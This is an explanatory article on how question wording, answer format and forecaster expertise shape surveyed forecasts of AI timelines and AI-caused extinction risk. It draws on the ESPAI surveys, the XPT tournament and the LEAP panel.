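# How question context and expertise change forecasts of AI capabilities and risk

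## What these forecasts are and who makes them

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do some kind of work, or of how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Governments, companies and researchers cite them when arguing about how soon to act and what to prepare for. Most well-known forecasts come from elicitation, a structured way of getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities, dates or quantities. The forecasters may be AI researchers, economists, policy analysts, or generalists with a good record of forecasting other things. Their forecasts differ a lot, and a single group can give very different answers to questions that look alike.

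Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Another question, with 774 answers, was about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, and HLMI would already be able to do every task.

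The "context" of a forecast can mean three things, which arguments about AI forecasts often fail to distinguish. The most superficial is the wording and answer format. Half of the ESPAI respondents got fixed-years questions, which ask for the probability that something happens within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, which ask how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled beliefs should give consistent forecasts in both formats.

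Context can also mean the subject of the question and any condition attached to it. ESPAI respondents forecast HLMI dates assuming that human science continues without major negative disruption. When they judged how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, they had to assume that it will exist at some point. Those judgments are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities given that another stated event happens. A person who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive could think disaster is likely if it does arrive but unlikely overall.

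Finally, forecasts can vary with the forecaster's field. A specialist works on the subject of the question. A superforecaster is a generalist with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. In one 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

The effect of a question's wording is much easier to study than the effect of a forecaster's field. ESPAI's organisers randomly assign respondents to versions of a question, so the groups are alike on average, and a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the difference in the questions. Researchers can't randomly assign people to professions, and superforecasters and AI researchers differ in training, in whom they talk to and in what drew them to the subject. Any of these differences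 could explain a gap between their forecasts.

### What the numbers mean

Each person's number is a subjective probability, a statement of how strongly that person expects something. There is no long record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The number has to be interpreted alongside the forecaster's other numbers. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the things they put at 10% will happen. A 10% that someone reached after months of work looks the same as one made up on the spot, and the ESPAI questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. Explicit models are an alternative, but their results vary widely. Grace and colleagues list several whose median dates for human-level or transformative AI range from 2052 to after the year 3000.

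Researchers usually summarize a group's forecasts with the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean was 9% because some people gave much higher numbers. The median alone doesn't show that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

Forecasts of dates need more processing. A cumulative forecast gives the probability that an event will have happened by each year, so its curve never falls. Each ESPAI respondent supplies three points on such a curve. The organisers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

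The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls this year the survey's median. That is a fair description of the averaged curve, but it is easy to misread as the median respondent's date. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%, the mean is 50%, but two of the three think HLMI probably won't arrive by then, and the middle person's even-odds date is later than 2047.

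Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2047. Where a question has a near deadline and a clear test, it eventually resolves: the event has happened or it has not, and the forecasters can get a score. A common one is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Brier scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Suppose two forecasters gave 10% and 25% to an event that then happened. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and the second scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Both did worse than a person who said 50%, because both thought the event unlikely, but the second did clearly better than the first.

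If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.0625, and the 10% forecaster would have won by a small margin. Over many such events, the 25% forecaster scores better if more than 17.5% of them happen. A single resolved question is therefore weak evidence about who has the better judgment, particularly when everybody thought the event unlikely. The score still gives people a reason to be honest, because someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 from saying so and a worse score of 0.1125 from saying 25%.

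### Where the forecasts come from

ESPAI has by far the most expert respondents of the three main sources. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The organisers invite researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, rather than choosing people for their eminence or their interest in the future. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 every author they could reach from five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the team collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459. A pilot showed that a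 $50 reward brought in substantially more answers, so the team offered it to everyone. About 15% responded, compared with 17% in 2022. Most questions went to a random fraction of the respondents, so the forecast date for a single task, such as folding laundry, comes from around 250 people.

If researchers who fear AI are more willing to fill in surveys about it, the 85% who did not respond are less worried than those who did, and the risk numbers will be too high. The organisers respond to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. They also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median chance that group gave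 of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the median does not depend on people who were already worried about AI, though it cannot rule out that the people who ignored the email differ in some other way. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher extinction numbers, so their lower response rate would make the survey's extinction numbers too low.

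The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 was much smaller, but it allows a direct comparison between kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together to debate their forecasts. According to Grace and colleagues, the question on extinction from AI drew answers from 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 people who work on existential risk in general, meaning threats of human extinction or something comparably bad. These groups are small, and only some of the 59 specialists work on AI. The specialists' median forecast was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%.

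Since June 2025 the same institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to a standing panel about once a month. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. LEAP's experts are chosen for their standing in a field, whereas ESPAI requires only one recent paper at a qualifying conference. Of LEAP's experts, 41 of the computer scientists and 54 of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. More than half of the experts are economists or policy people. The public members are mostly people who were especially active in earlier studies. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population, which corrects for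 differences such as age but probably not for unusual engagement. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. Many of the questions have deadlines within a few years, so LEAP can build up a record of scored forecasts, which surveys about mid-century cannot do.

### When a different answer is a mistake

A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. Most of the disagreement is about which changes should not matter. Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions are a clear example, because they ask about the same event and differ only in whether the respondent supplies the probability or the year. The fixed-years version produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. At least one of the two sets of dates must misstate what the respondents believe, and nobody knows which.

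Other changes in wording change the event being forecast. The chance that AI causes human extinction within the next 100 years differs from the chance that it ever does, and a careful person may well give two numbers. Giving the shorter period the higher number would be a contradiction because, as AI Impacts notes, a 5% chance within a century means at least a 5% chance over all time. Someone who gave 5% for both periods might think that all the danger falls in this century.

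Many comparisons are harder to classify, including the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues would count it as a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, but they do not know what explains it. If a gap is a framing effect, neither number deserves much trust by itself, but if the questions differ in meaning, both numbers may be sound, and a ministry planning for lost jobs should use the question about jobs.

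In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions account for only some of the disagreement about AI timelines. They find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models largely drafted the report, under human direction and review.

There are four main views of why forecasts vary. The first is that much of a forecast depends on how the question is worded, whoever answers it. The second is that specialists know things about AI that other people do not, so their forecasts deserve the most weight. The third gives the most weight to skilled generalists instead, because forecasting is a separate skill that does not come with knowledge of a subject. The fourth is that forecasters disagree because of their worldviews, meaning the broad beliefs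 they bring to every question about AI, such as how quickly technology can change the world and how easily societies break down.

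## The case that wording shapes forecasts of AI capabilities

ESPAI respondents give very different forecasts depending on how a question is worded. In 2023, half of the sample was asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and the median answer was 20 years. The other half was asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years, and the median answer was 30%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the answers by several more decades.

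### One set of beliefs, two formats

The two question formats look almost interchangeable. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, one version reads "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent sees only one format throughout the survey, to limit confusion, so ESPAI's data can't show whether an individual would answer the two formats inconsistently. They only allow a comparison between the two random halves of the sample.

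To see what consistency would look like, imagine a researcher, Ana, who thinks that in any year in which HLMI has not yet arrived there is a 2% chance that it will. Her probability that HLMI exists within *t* years is

P(*t*) = 1 − 0.98^*t*

If Ana gets the fixed-years version, she applies the formula to 10, 20 and 40 years and answers 18%, 33% and 55%. If she gets the fixed-probabilities version, she solves the formula for the number of years and answers about 5 years for a 10% chance, 34 years for 50% and 114 years for 90%. The two sets of answers share no points, but all six points lie on one curve. From the first set alone, an analyst would place her 50% date between 20 and 40 years away, which is consistent with the 34 years in the second set.

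A similar check works on a group of real respondents, even though they don't answer from a formula and each person sees only one version of the question. Suppose the median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years. Then at least half of the group thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years, so the median probability for 20 years should be 50% or more. The table applies this check to the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski.

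| Milestone and survey | Fixed probabilities: median years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver, 2016 | 5, 10, 20 | 50% in 10 years, 75% in 20, 95% in 50 |
| AI researcher, 2016 | 25, 50, 100 | 0% in 10 years, 1% in 20, 10% in 50 |
| HLMI, 2016 | 15, 40, 100 | 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20, 30% in 40 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5, 20, 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
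| FAOL, 2016 | 50, 90, 200 | 0% in 10 years, 0.01% in 20, 3% in 50 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40, 70, 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

In 2016, the group asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing answered 40 years, while the group asked how likely it was within 40 years answered only 30%. The organisers had meant to ask the second group about 50 years, but a typo changed this to 40, which made the two answers directly comparable. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance was 20 years away in one question format and 40 in the other.

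The two groups disagreed least when the milestone seemed close. In 2016, both gave automated truck driving a 50% chance within 10 years, and they differed only at 20 years, where one group gave 90% and the other 75%. For automating the job of AI researcher, one group gave a 50% chance within 50 years and the other gave 10%. This fits the idea that wording matters most when forecasters know least. Machine learning researchers in 2016 knew roughly how far self-driving vehicles had come, but they had very little evidence about what would happen half a century later.

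Wording affects forecasts of near milestones less, but it still affects them. In 2023, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043 for the job of retail salesperson, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities respondents put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. AI Impacts also got later forecasts with the fixed-years format for most of the questions it tested on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The effect therefore also occurs among people who aren't AI researchers, as the wording view predicts.

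### How far the format moves the date

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used a regression to estimate the effect in the 2016 survey, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and the region where a respondent studied. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of years until the date by which the respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. The fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.34, which multiplies the years by e^−0.34, or about 0.71. The format therefore made timelines about 29% shorter, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 49% shorter. Region had a larger influence than format, since having studied in North America rather than Asia multiplied the timeline by nearly three.

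A separate 2019 survey found a larger effect. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The paper reported that, among the 289 researchers analyzed, those given the fixed-probabilities format gave timelines "57% shorter" than the others. That figure appears to be the regression coefficient, −0.57, read as a percentage. Because the outcome was again a logarithm, the coefficient means that timelines were about 57% as long, or 43% shorter (95% interval about 17% to 61%).

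Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing the result to add that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Their model tests many possible influences at once, and some will look important by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because respondents were assigned a question format at random and the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction, but it may have inflated the effect's size.

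The same team went back to the 2016 respondents and compared the old and new HLMI answers of 49 people who had the same question format both times. Forecasts in the fixed-years group changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while those in the fixed-probabilities group showed no sign of change (p = 0.86). The groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single format may not track changes in opinion reliably.

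In 2023, the fixed-probabilities format halved the timeline. Grace and colleagues report that the combined curve reached 50% after 17 years for the half of the sample given that format and after 34 years for the half given fixed years. The estimates of 29%, 43% and 50% show that the effect is large and consistently in the same direction. They don't show that it is growing, because they come from different calculations and the 2019 survey used its own definition of HLMI.

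Nobody has established why the fixed-probabilities question produces earlier dates. An obvious possible explanation is its assumption that the probability of HLMI will reach 90% one day, but people who doubt that assumption would make the dates later. A person who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that HLMI never exists cannot give an accurate date for 90%. Some respondents seem to have dealt with this by entering enormous numbers, since the mean answer in 2023 for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

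A better guess may be that people asked for a year imagine HLMI arriving and then estimate when, while people asked for a probability feel freer to doubt the whole idea and give a low number. This guess fits the direction of the effect, but ESPAI was not designed to test it. According to Grace and colleagues, earlier forecasting research had found differences between the two formats but had not made clear which is more accurate.

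### Every task or every occupation

The choice between HLMI and FAOL moves the forecasts much further than the choice of format. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50% in each edition, as Grace and colleagues give them:

| Edition | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts introduced the occupations question in 2016 as a second way to ask about human-level AI, to reduce the noise from any single wording, and the 2022 questionnaire labels that block of questions "HLMI via jobs". If jobs are made up of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents forecast it later. In 2016, the forecasts were inconsistent even for a single job, with fixed-probabilities medians of 40 years for every task and 50 years for the work of an AI researcher.

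The gap also appears at the near end of the forecast. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, roughly 4 and 14 years away. This 10-year gap is smaller than the 69-year gap at the 50% point, but at both points the occupations wording made the wait between three and four times as long.

The effects of the two formats and the two events also compound. In 2016, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference. In 2023, one randomly assigned group of AI researchers put a 50% chance on every task being automated within 20 years, while another put a 10% chance on every occupation being automated within 50.

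Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap but don't claim to know which is right. The survey's other results allow a rough test of each.

One difference is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL dates might be later because respondents allow for wars, bans or economic collapse. To explain the whole gap this way, respondents would have to be extremely pessimistic. In Adamczewski's reproduction of the survey's usual method, the chance of FAOL reaches only 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If the two events are really the same, and *q* is the chance that science avoids major disruption until 2051, then the chance of FAOL by that year must be at least *q* × 0.5. This is 20% or less only if *q* is at most 0.4, so respondents would on average have to expect at least a 60% chance of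 a major disruption within 28 years. The missing instruction may explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

Respondents' examples count against another possible explanation, that the word "occupation" brings physical work to mind in a way that "task" does not. Before the FAOL question, the 2023 survey asked them to name an existing job that would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Some healthcare work is physical, but if respondents had been thinking mainly about the limits of robots' manual skills, they would surely have named more trades and fewer jobs like their own.

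Perhaps respondents think a job is more than a list of tasks. An employee has to notice what needs doing, answer for mistakes and pursue several goals over months. "Every task" ought to include those things, but a quick reader may picture short, separate exercises. If this were the main explanation, individual jobs should get late dates too, and most did not. In 2016, the median forecasts for a 50% chance of automation were 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail salespeople and 30 for surgeons, all earlier than the 40 years for HLMI. Respondents gave late dates for AI researchers, for the job they named as one of the last to be automated, and for all jobs together.

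That pattern suggests that the order of the questions affects the answers. People reach the FAOL question only after considering four specific jobs and then trying to think of one of the hardest to automate. In 2016, the median even-odds date was 100 years away for that hardest job and 90 years away for FAOL. The fixed-years answers were also close, at 3.5% and 3% within 50 years. Respondents seem to have answered the question about all jobs by thinking of the hard job they had just named. Forecasting HLMI logically requires the same search, since a single hard-to-automate task would be enough to delay it, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to do it.

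On this account, it is hard to say which answer is better. Answering the job questions first may have made people think properly about what "all" means, in which case the later dates deserve more trust. Or dwelling on one difficult job may have made full automation feel remote. An experiment could separate the effect of order from the effect of definition by asking one random group about FAOL without the job questions and another about HLMI after them. AI Impacts asked about the jobs before FAOL in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its data can't separate the two effects.

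ESPAI also has a third way to estimate when AI will reach human-level performance. It asks researchers how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need 15 more at the same pace. Robin Hanson, the economist who devised this approach, had found that it suggested much longer timelines than direct questions did. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, against 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This result favours the HLMI date, though it covers only each respondent's own area and leaves out anything that no area of AI yet studies.

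### What counts as feasible

The remaining explanation is that people misread FAOL as a forecast about the economy. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, which would require firms to buy the machines, regulators to allow them and customers to accept them. But both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Taken literally, FAOL is the easier test, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, while the HLMI question asks when such machines will exist.

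Readers can easily overlook instructions of this kind. Sarma and colleagues, in a review devoted to AI forecasting, describe the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", and some respondents to a 15-minute survey probably read the question that way too. Adamczewski also finds that opinion on FAOL by 2080 or 2100 splits into a cluster near zero and a cluster near certainty, while opinion on HLMI does not. This may be a further sign that respondents read the FAOL question in two ways, although the split could also reflect disagreement about AI itself.

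The 2019 survey provides more evidence that definitions affect forecasts less than they should. Its definition of HLMI was much easier to satisfy than ESPAI's, because it left out up to a tenth of economically relevant tasks, required machines only to beat the median worker, and did not require them to be cheaper. It should therefore have produced clearly earlier dates. But when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, they got a 50% chance by 2060 for the easier milestone in the 2019 data and by 2058 for the harder one in the 2016 data.

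The same survey made the test for narrower milestones stricter. In 2016, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could, if it chose, do it within a year. The 2019 definition required that someone had already done it and made it public. The stricter test should have pushed dates back, but 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier. The date for an AI writing a bestselling novel, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Three years of progress in language models could explain the shift, and the new respondents may have differed from the old ones.

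Some of the 2019 evidence suggests that researchers do respond to the definition of HLMI. The 49 returning respondents, who got the harder 2016 definition again, gave a date of 2076, 16 years later than new respondents gave for the easier one. Careful reading would produce a difference in that direction. But the returning group was small and self-selected, and its members had also given a somewhat later date than the full sample in 2016. Together, the results suggest that researchers respond only weakly to changes in the definition, which should affect their forecasts, and strongly to changes in format, which should not. This makes the dates less reliable than a large framing effect alone would.

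### LEAP's three scenarios

A forecast can also mislead readers if the published summary describes a different question from the one people answered. LEAP is meant to inform government, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the project, describes its panelists as experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". One of its most quotable results came from a question on slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finish years of research in weeks or less, program better than anyone alive and discover cancer cures by itself. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistive technology but not a transformative one. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, put the average expert's chance of rapid progress at 23% and of slow progress at 28%, which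 leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

Critics object that there is no option below "slow". Panelists who expected AI to stall in 2025 would have had to choose the same option as those who expected five years of steady, useful improvement, so readers can't tell from the 28% how much weight experts gave to stagnation. The choice of options may also have shifted the other numbers. Someone unsure about the three scenarios may treat the middle one as the sensible default, and a fourth option at the bottom would have changed which scenario was in the middle. The size of any such effect is unknown because no random part of the panel received a second version of the question.

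The other objection concerns what the percentages measure. The panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, once 2030 had come, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how probable each scenario was. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* argued that the announcement had probably "quite significantly misreported" the result by presenting these predicted shares as probabilities.

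Panelists can predict the same share of "rapid" answers while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is, as three invented panelists show. Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be unmistakably rapid. He expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is and 5% if it isn't, so his predicted share is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5% = 23%. Carla is certain that the picture in 2030 will be unclear, with 23% of the panel seeing rapid progress and the rest not. She also answers 23%, although she gives no chance to the panel as a whole judging progress rapid. Dev gives rapid progress a 40% chance, but he expects only 55% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. His answer is 0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 2%, or about 23%.

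The institute's approach can reasonably be defended. Somebody has to judge whether the world of 2030 resembles a scenario that mentions novels and cancer cures, and a vote of the panel gives an outcome to score the forecasts against. If experts mostly agree in 2030, everyone will be in Ben's position and the predicted share will be close to the probability. But the scenarios combine many abilities that may arrive years apart, and experts would split if only some had arrived. The critics are right that the predicted share and the probability need separate names. The institute has since revised both the report and the announcement, as the critic acknowledged.

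In its April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for timelines for the rapid scenario (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A date is easier to interpret than a predicted vote, though panelists may still disagree about how much of the scenario must come true before it counts.

### Why ESPAI keeps several wordings

AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, concedes most of the case against the survey's numbers. Its list of the survey's most serious weaknesses begins with experts' predictions being "inconsistent and unreliable", with different wordings often producing different answers. The team considers this a reason to ask questions in several ways, so that it can test whether apparently unimportant choices affect the result. Early surveys showed that they do, so the team has kept all the versions and points out the differences when it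 reports results. A survey with a single wording would presumably be just as sensitive, but its results would not reveal it.

This is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it gives less support to any particular date. The team gives the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats equal weight and publishes the combined curve. That is a sensible hedge when nobody knows which format is better, but the errors cancel only if one format's dates are too early by about as much as the other's are too late.

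The team publishes separate dates for HLMI and FAOL and leaves readers to choose between them. Adamczewski, who prefers to merge the two, looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave at least one of the dates, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that articles tend to leave out both the later FAOL date and the warning about wording.

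When two editions of ESPAI ask the same questions in the same words, a change in wording can't explain a shift in the answers. From 2022 to 2023 the combined HLMI forecast fell from 37 years away to 24, and even the half of the 2023 sample given the fixed-years format, which produces later forecasts, was at 34. Among people given the fixed-probabilities format, the change was far larger than chance would produce (p = 0.0001), and the FAOL date moved earlier too (p = 0.005). AI Impacts gave its results from the 2024 edition, which surveyed 1,580 researchers, the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the shift has continued. ESPAI is much better evidence that AI researchers have been shortening their timelines than it is for any particular year, such as 2047 or 2116.

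## The case that wording shapes forecasts of AI risk

Wording can change forecasts of catastrophe far more than forecasts of dates. Switching between ESPAI's two question formats changes the predicted time until HLMI by a factor of about two. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, asking the question in a new way lowered the median probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

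### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Most came from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up parts of the tournament with the institute. The graduates answered some of the same questions as the tournament's forecasters, including how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100 from any cause and how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100.

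Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described a follow-up with the same people in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each kind of extinction.

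| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, which would justify enormous spending on prevention. A 1 in 30 million chance means about 270, which would justify very little.

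The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes stayed roughly the same, at two-fifths in the first round and half in the second. People may have some sense of how the risks compare but almost no sense of their absolute size. But the two answers would also look similar if people simply picked a number near the bottom of the list for both questions.

### Examples, odds or both

The survey can't show whether the examples or the odds format caused the drop, because both changed at once. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have guessed that the organisers thought their first answers were too high. To separate these causes, the institute would have needed one group that gave odds without seeing examples and another that saw the examples but gave percentages.

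A later round suggests that the examples mattered a lot. The institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that several respondents then chose the lowest number still on it. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Both of the original medians are within a factor of three of the 1 in 10 million example. Karger says these respondents may be badly calibrated or may only be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low. In either case, 1 in 30 million is a poor measure of what they believe, since a different list would have produced a different number.

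The format probably mattered too. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three experiments in which people estimated the likelihood of uncommon hazards on different numeric scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing people comparison risks did not weaken this effect. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events but had less effect on estimates of more common hazards. If the same holds for extinction, the odds format and the examples each contributed to the drop.

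A percentage scale might produce high answers for a few reasons, the simplest being that people think in whole numbers. The smallest whole-number answer above zero is 1%, so someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" may choose 1% or 2% without meaning one in a hundred or one in fifty. Asking for odds instead brings lotteries to mind, and the same person may then answer one in a million.

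People also differ in which numbers sound low to them. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI on a podcast while putting the chance of it causing human extinction at around 15%. Karger's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, thought that 1% and 6% were high. If two people can express the same degree of worry with numbers that far apart, their forecasts may differ without their disagreeing about AI.

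Even people who forecast regularly get little practice with tiny probabilities. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not happen, so nobody finds out whether a forecast of 1% or one in a million was closer. Brier scoring hardly helps, because the expected penalty for misreporting a belief is the square of the difference between the belief and the answer. Someone who believes 1 in 30 million but says 2% expects a penalty of only about 0.0004. The expected penalty for believing 10% but saying 25% is over 50 times as large.

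### Whether the lower number is better

The second-round answers are not necessarily more accurate just because people had more information, though examples can help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to about 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true answer at around 1 in 50,000. This is one person and one question, but it shows that examples don't always lower people's estimates.

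But extinction by AI has no known rate, unlike death from a bee sting. The finding that comparisons reduce overestimates of rare events supports the lower number only if extinction by AI is a rare event, which is the point in dispute.

There is also a general reason to distrust tiny probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

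P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is 300 times the original estimate. To defend 1 in 30 million, a person would need to be nearly certain about how AI will develop over the rest of the century, and it's hard to believe that the median survey respondent was. Ord and colleagues give a good reason to reject extremely low numbers, but their argument doesn't show that 2% is right. The most plausible reading is that most of the public respondents had no particular probability in mind and put one together from whatever the question supplied.

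### ESPAI's four questions

ESPAI also varies the wording of its questions about extinction, though less drastically. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, nearly every respondent answered two of them. In the first, which everyone got, respondents divided 100% among possible long-run impacts of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The second was chosen at random from three questions that were more direct and all had the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

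| What the respondent gives a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

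The question about control covers only one way AI could cause disaster. Any future in which humans go extinct because they can't control AI is also one in which AI advances cause extinction, so this question should get the lower probability, but respondents gave it the higher one in both 2022 and 2023. The difference between the 2023 means is 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect because answers bunch at round numbers. About 51% of respondents to the control question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with somewhere between 41% and 50% on the other two direct questions.

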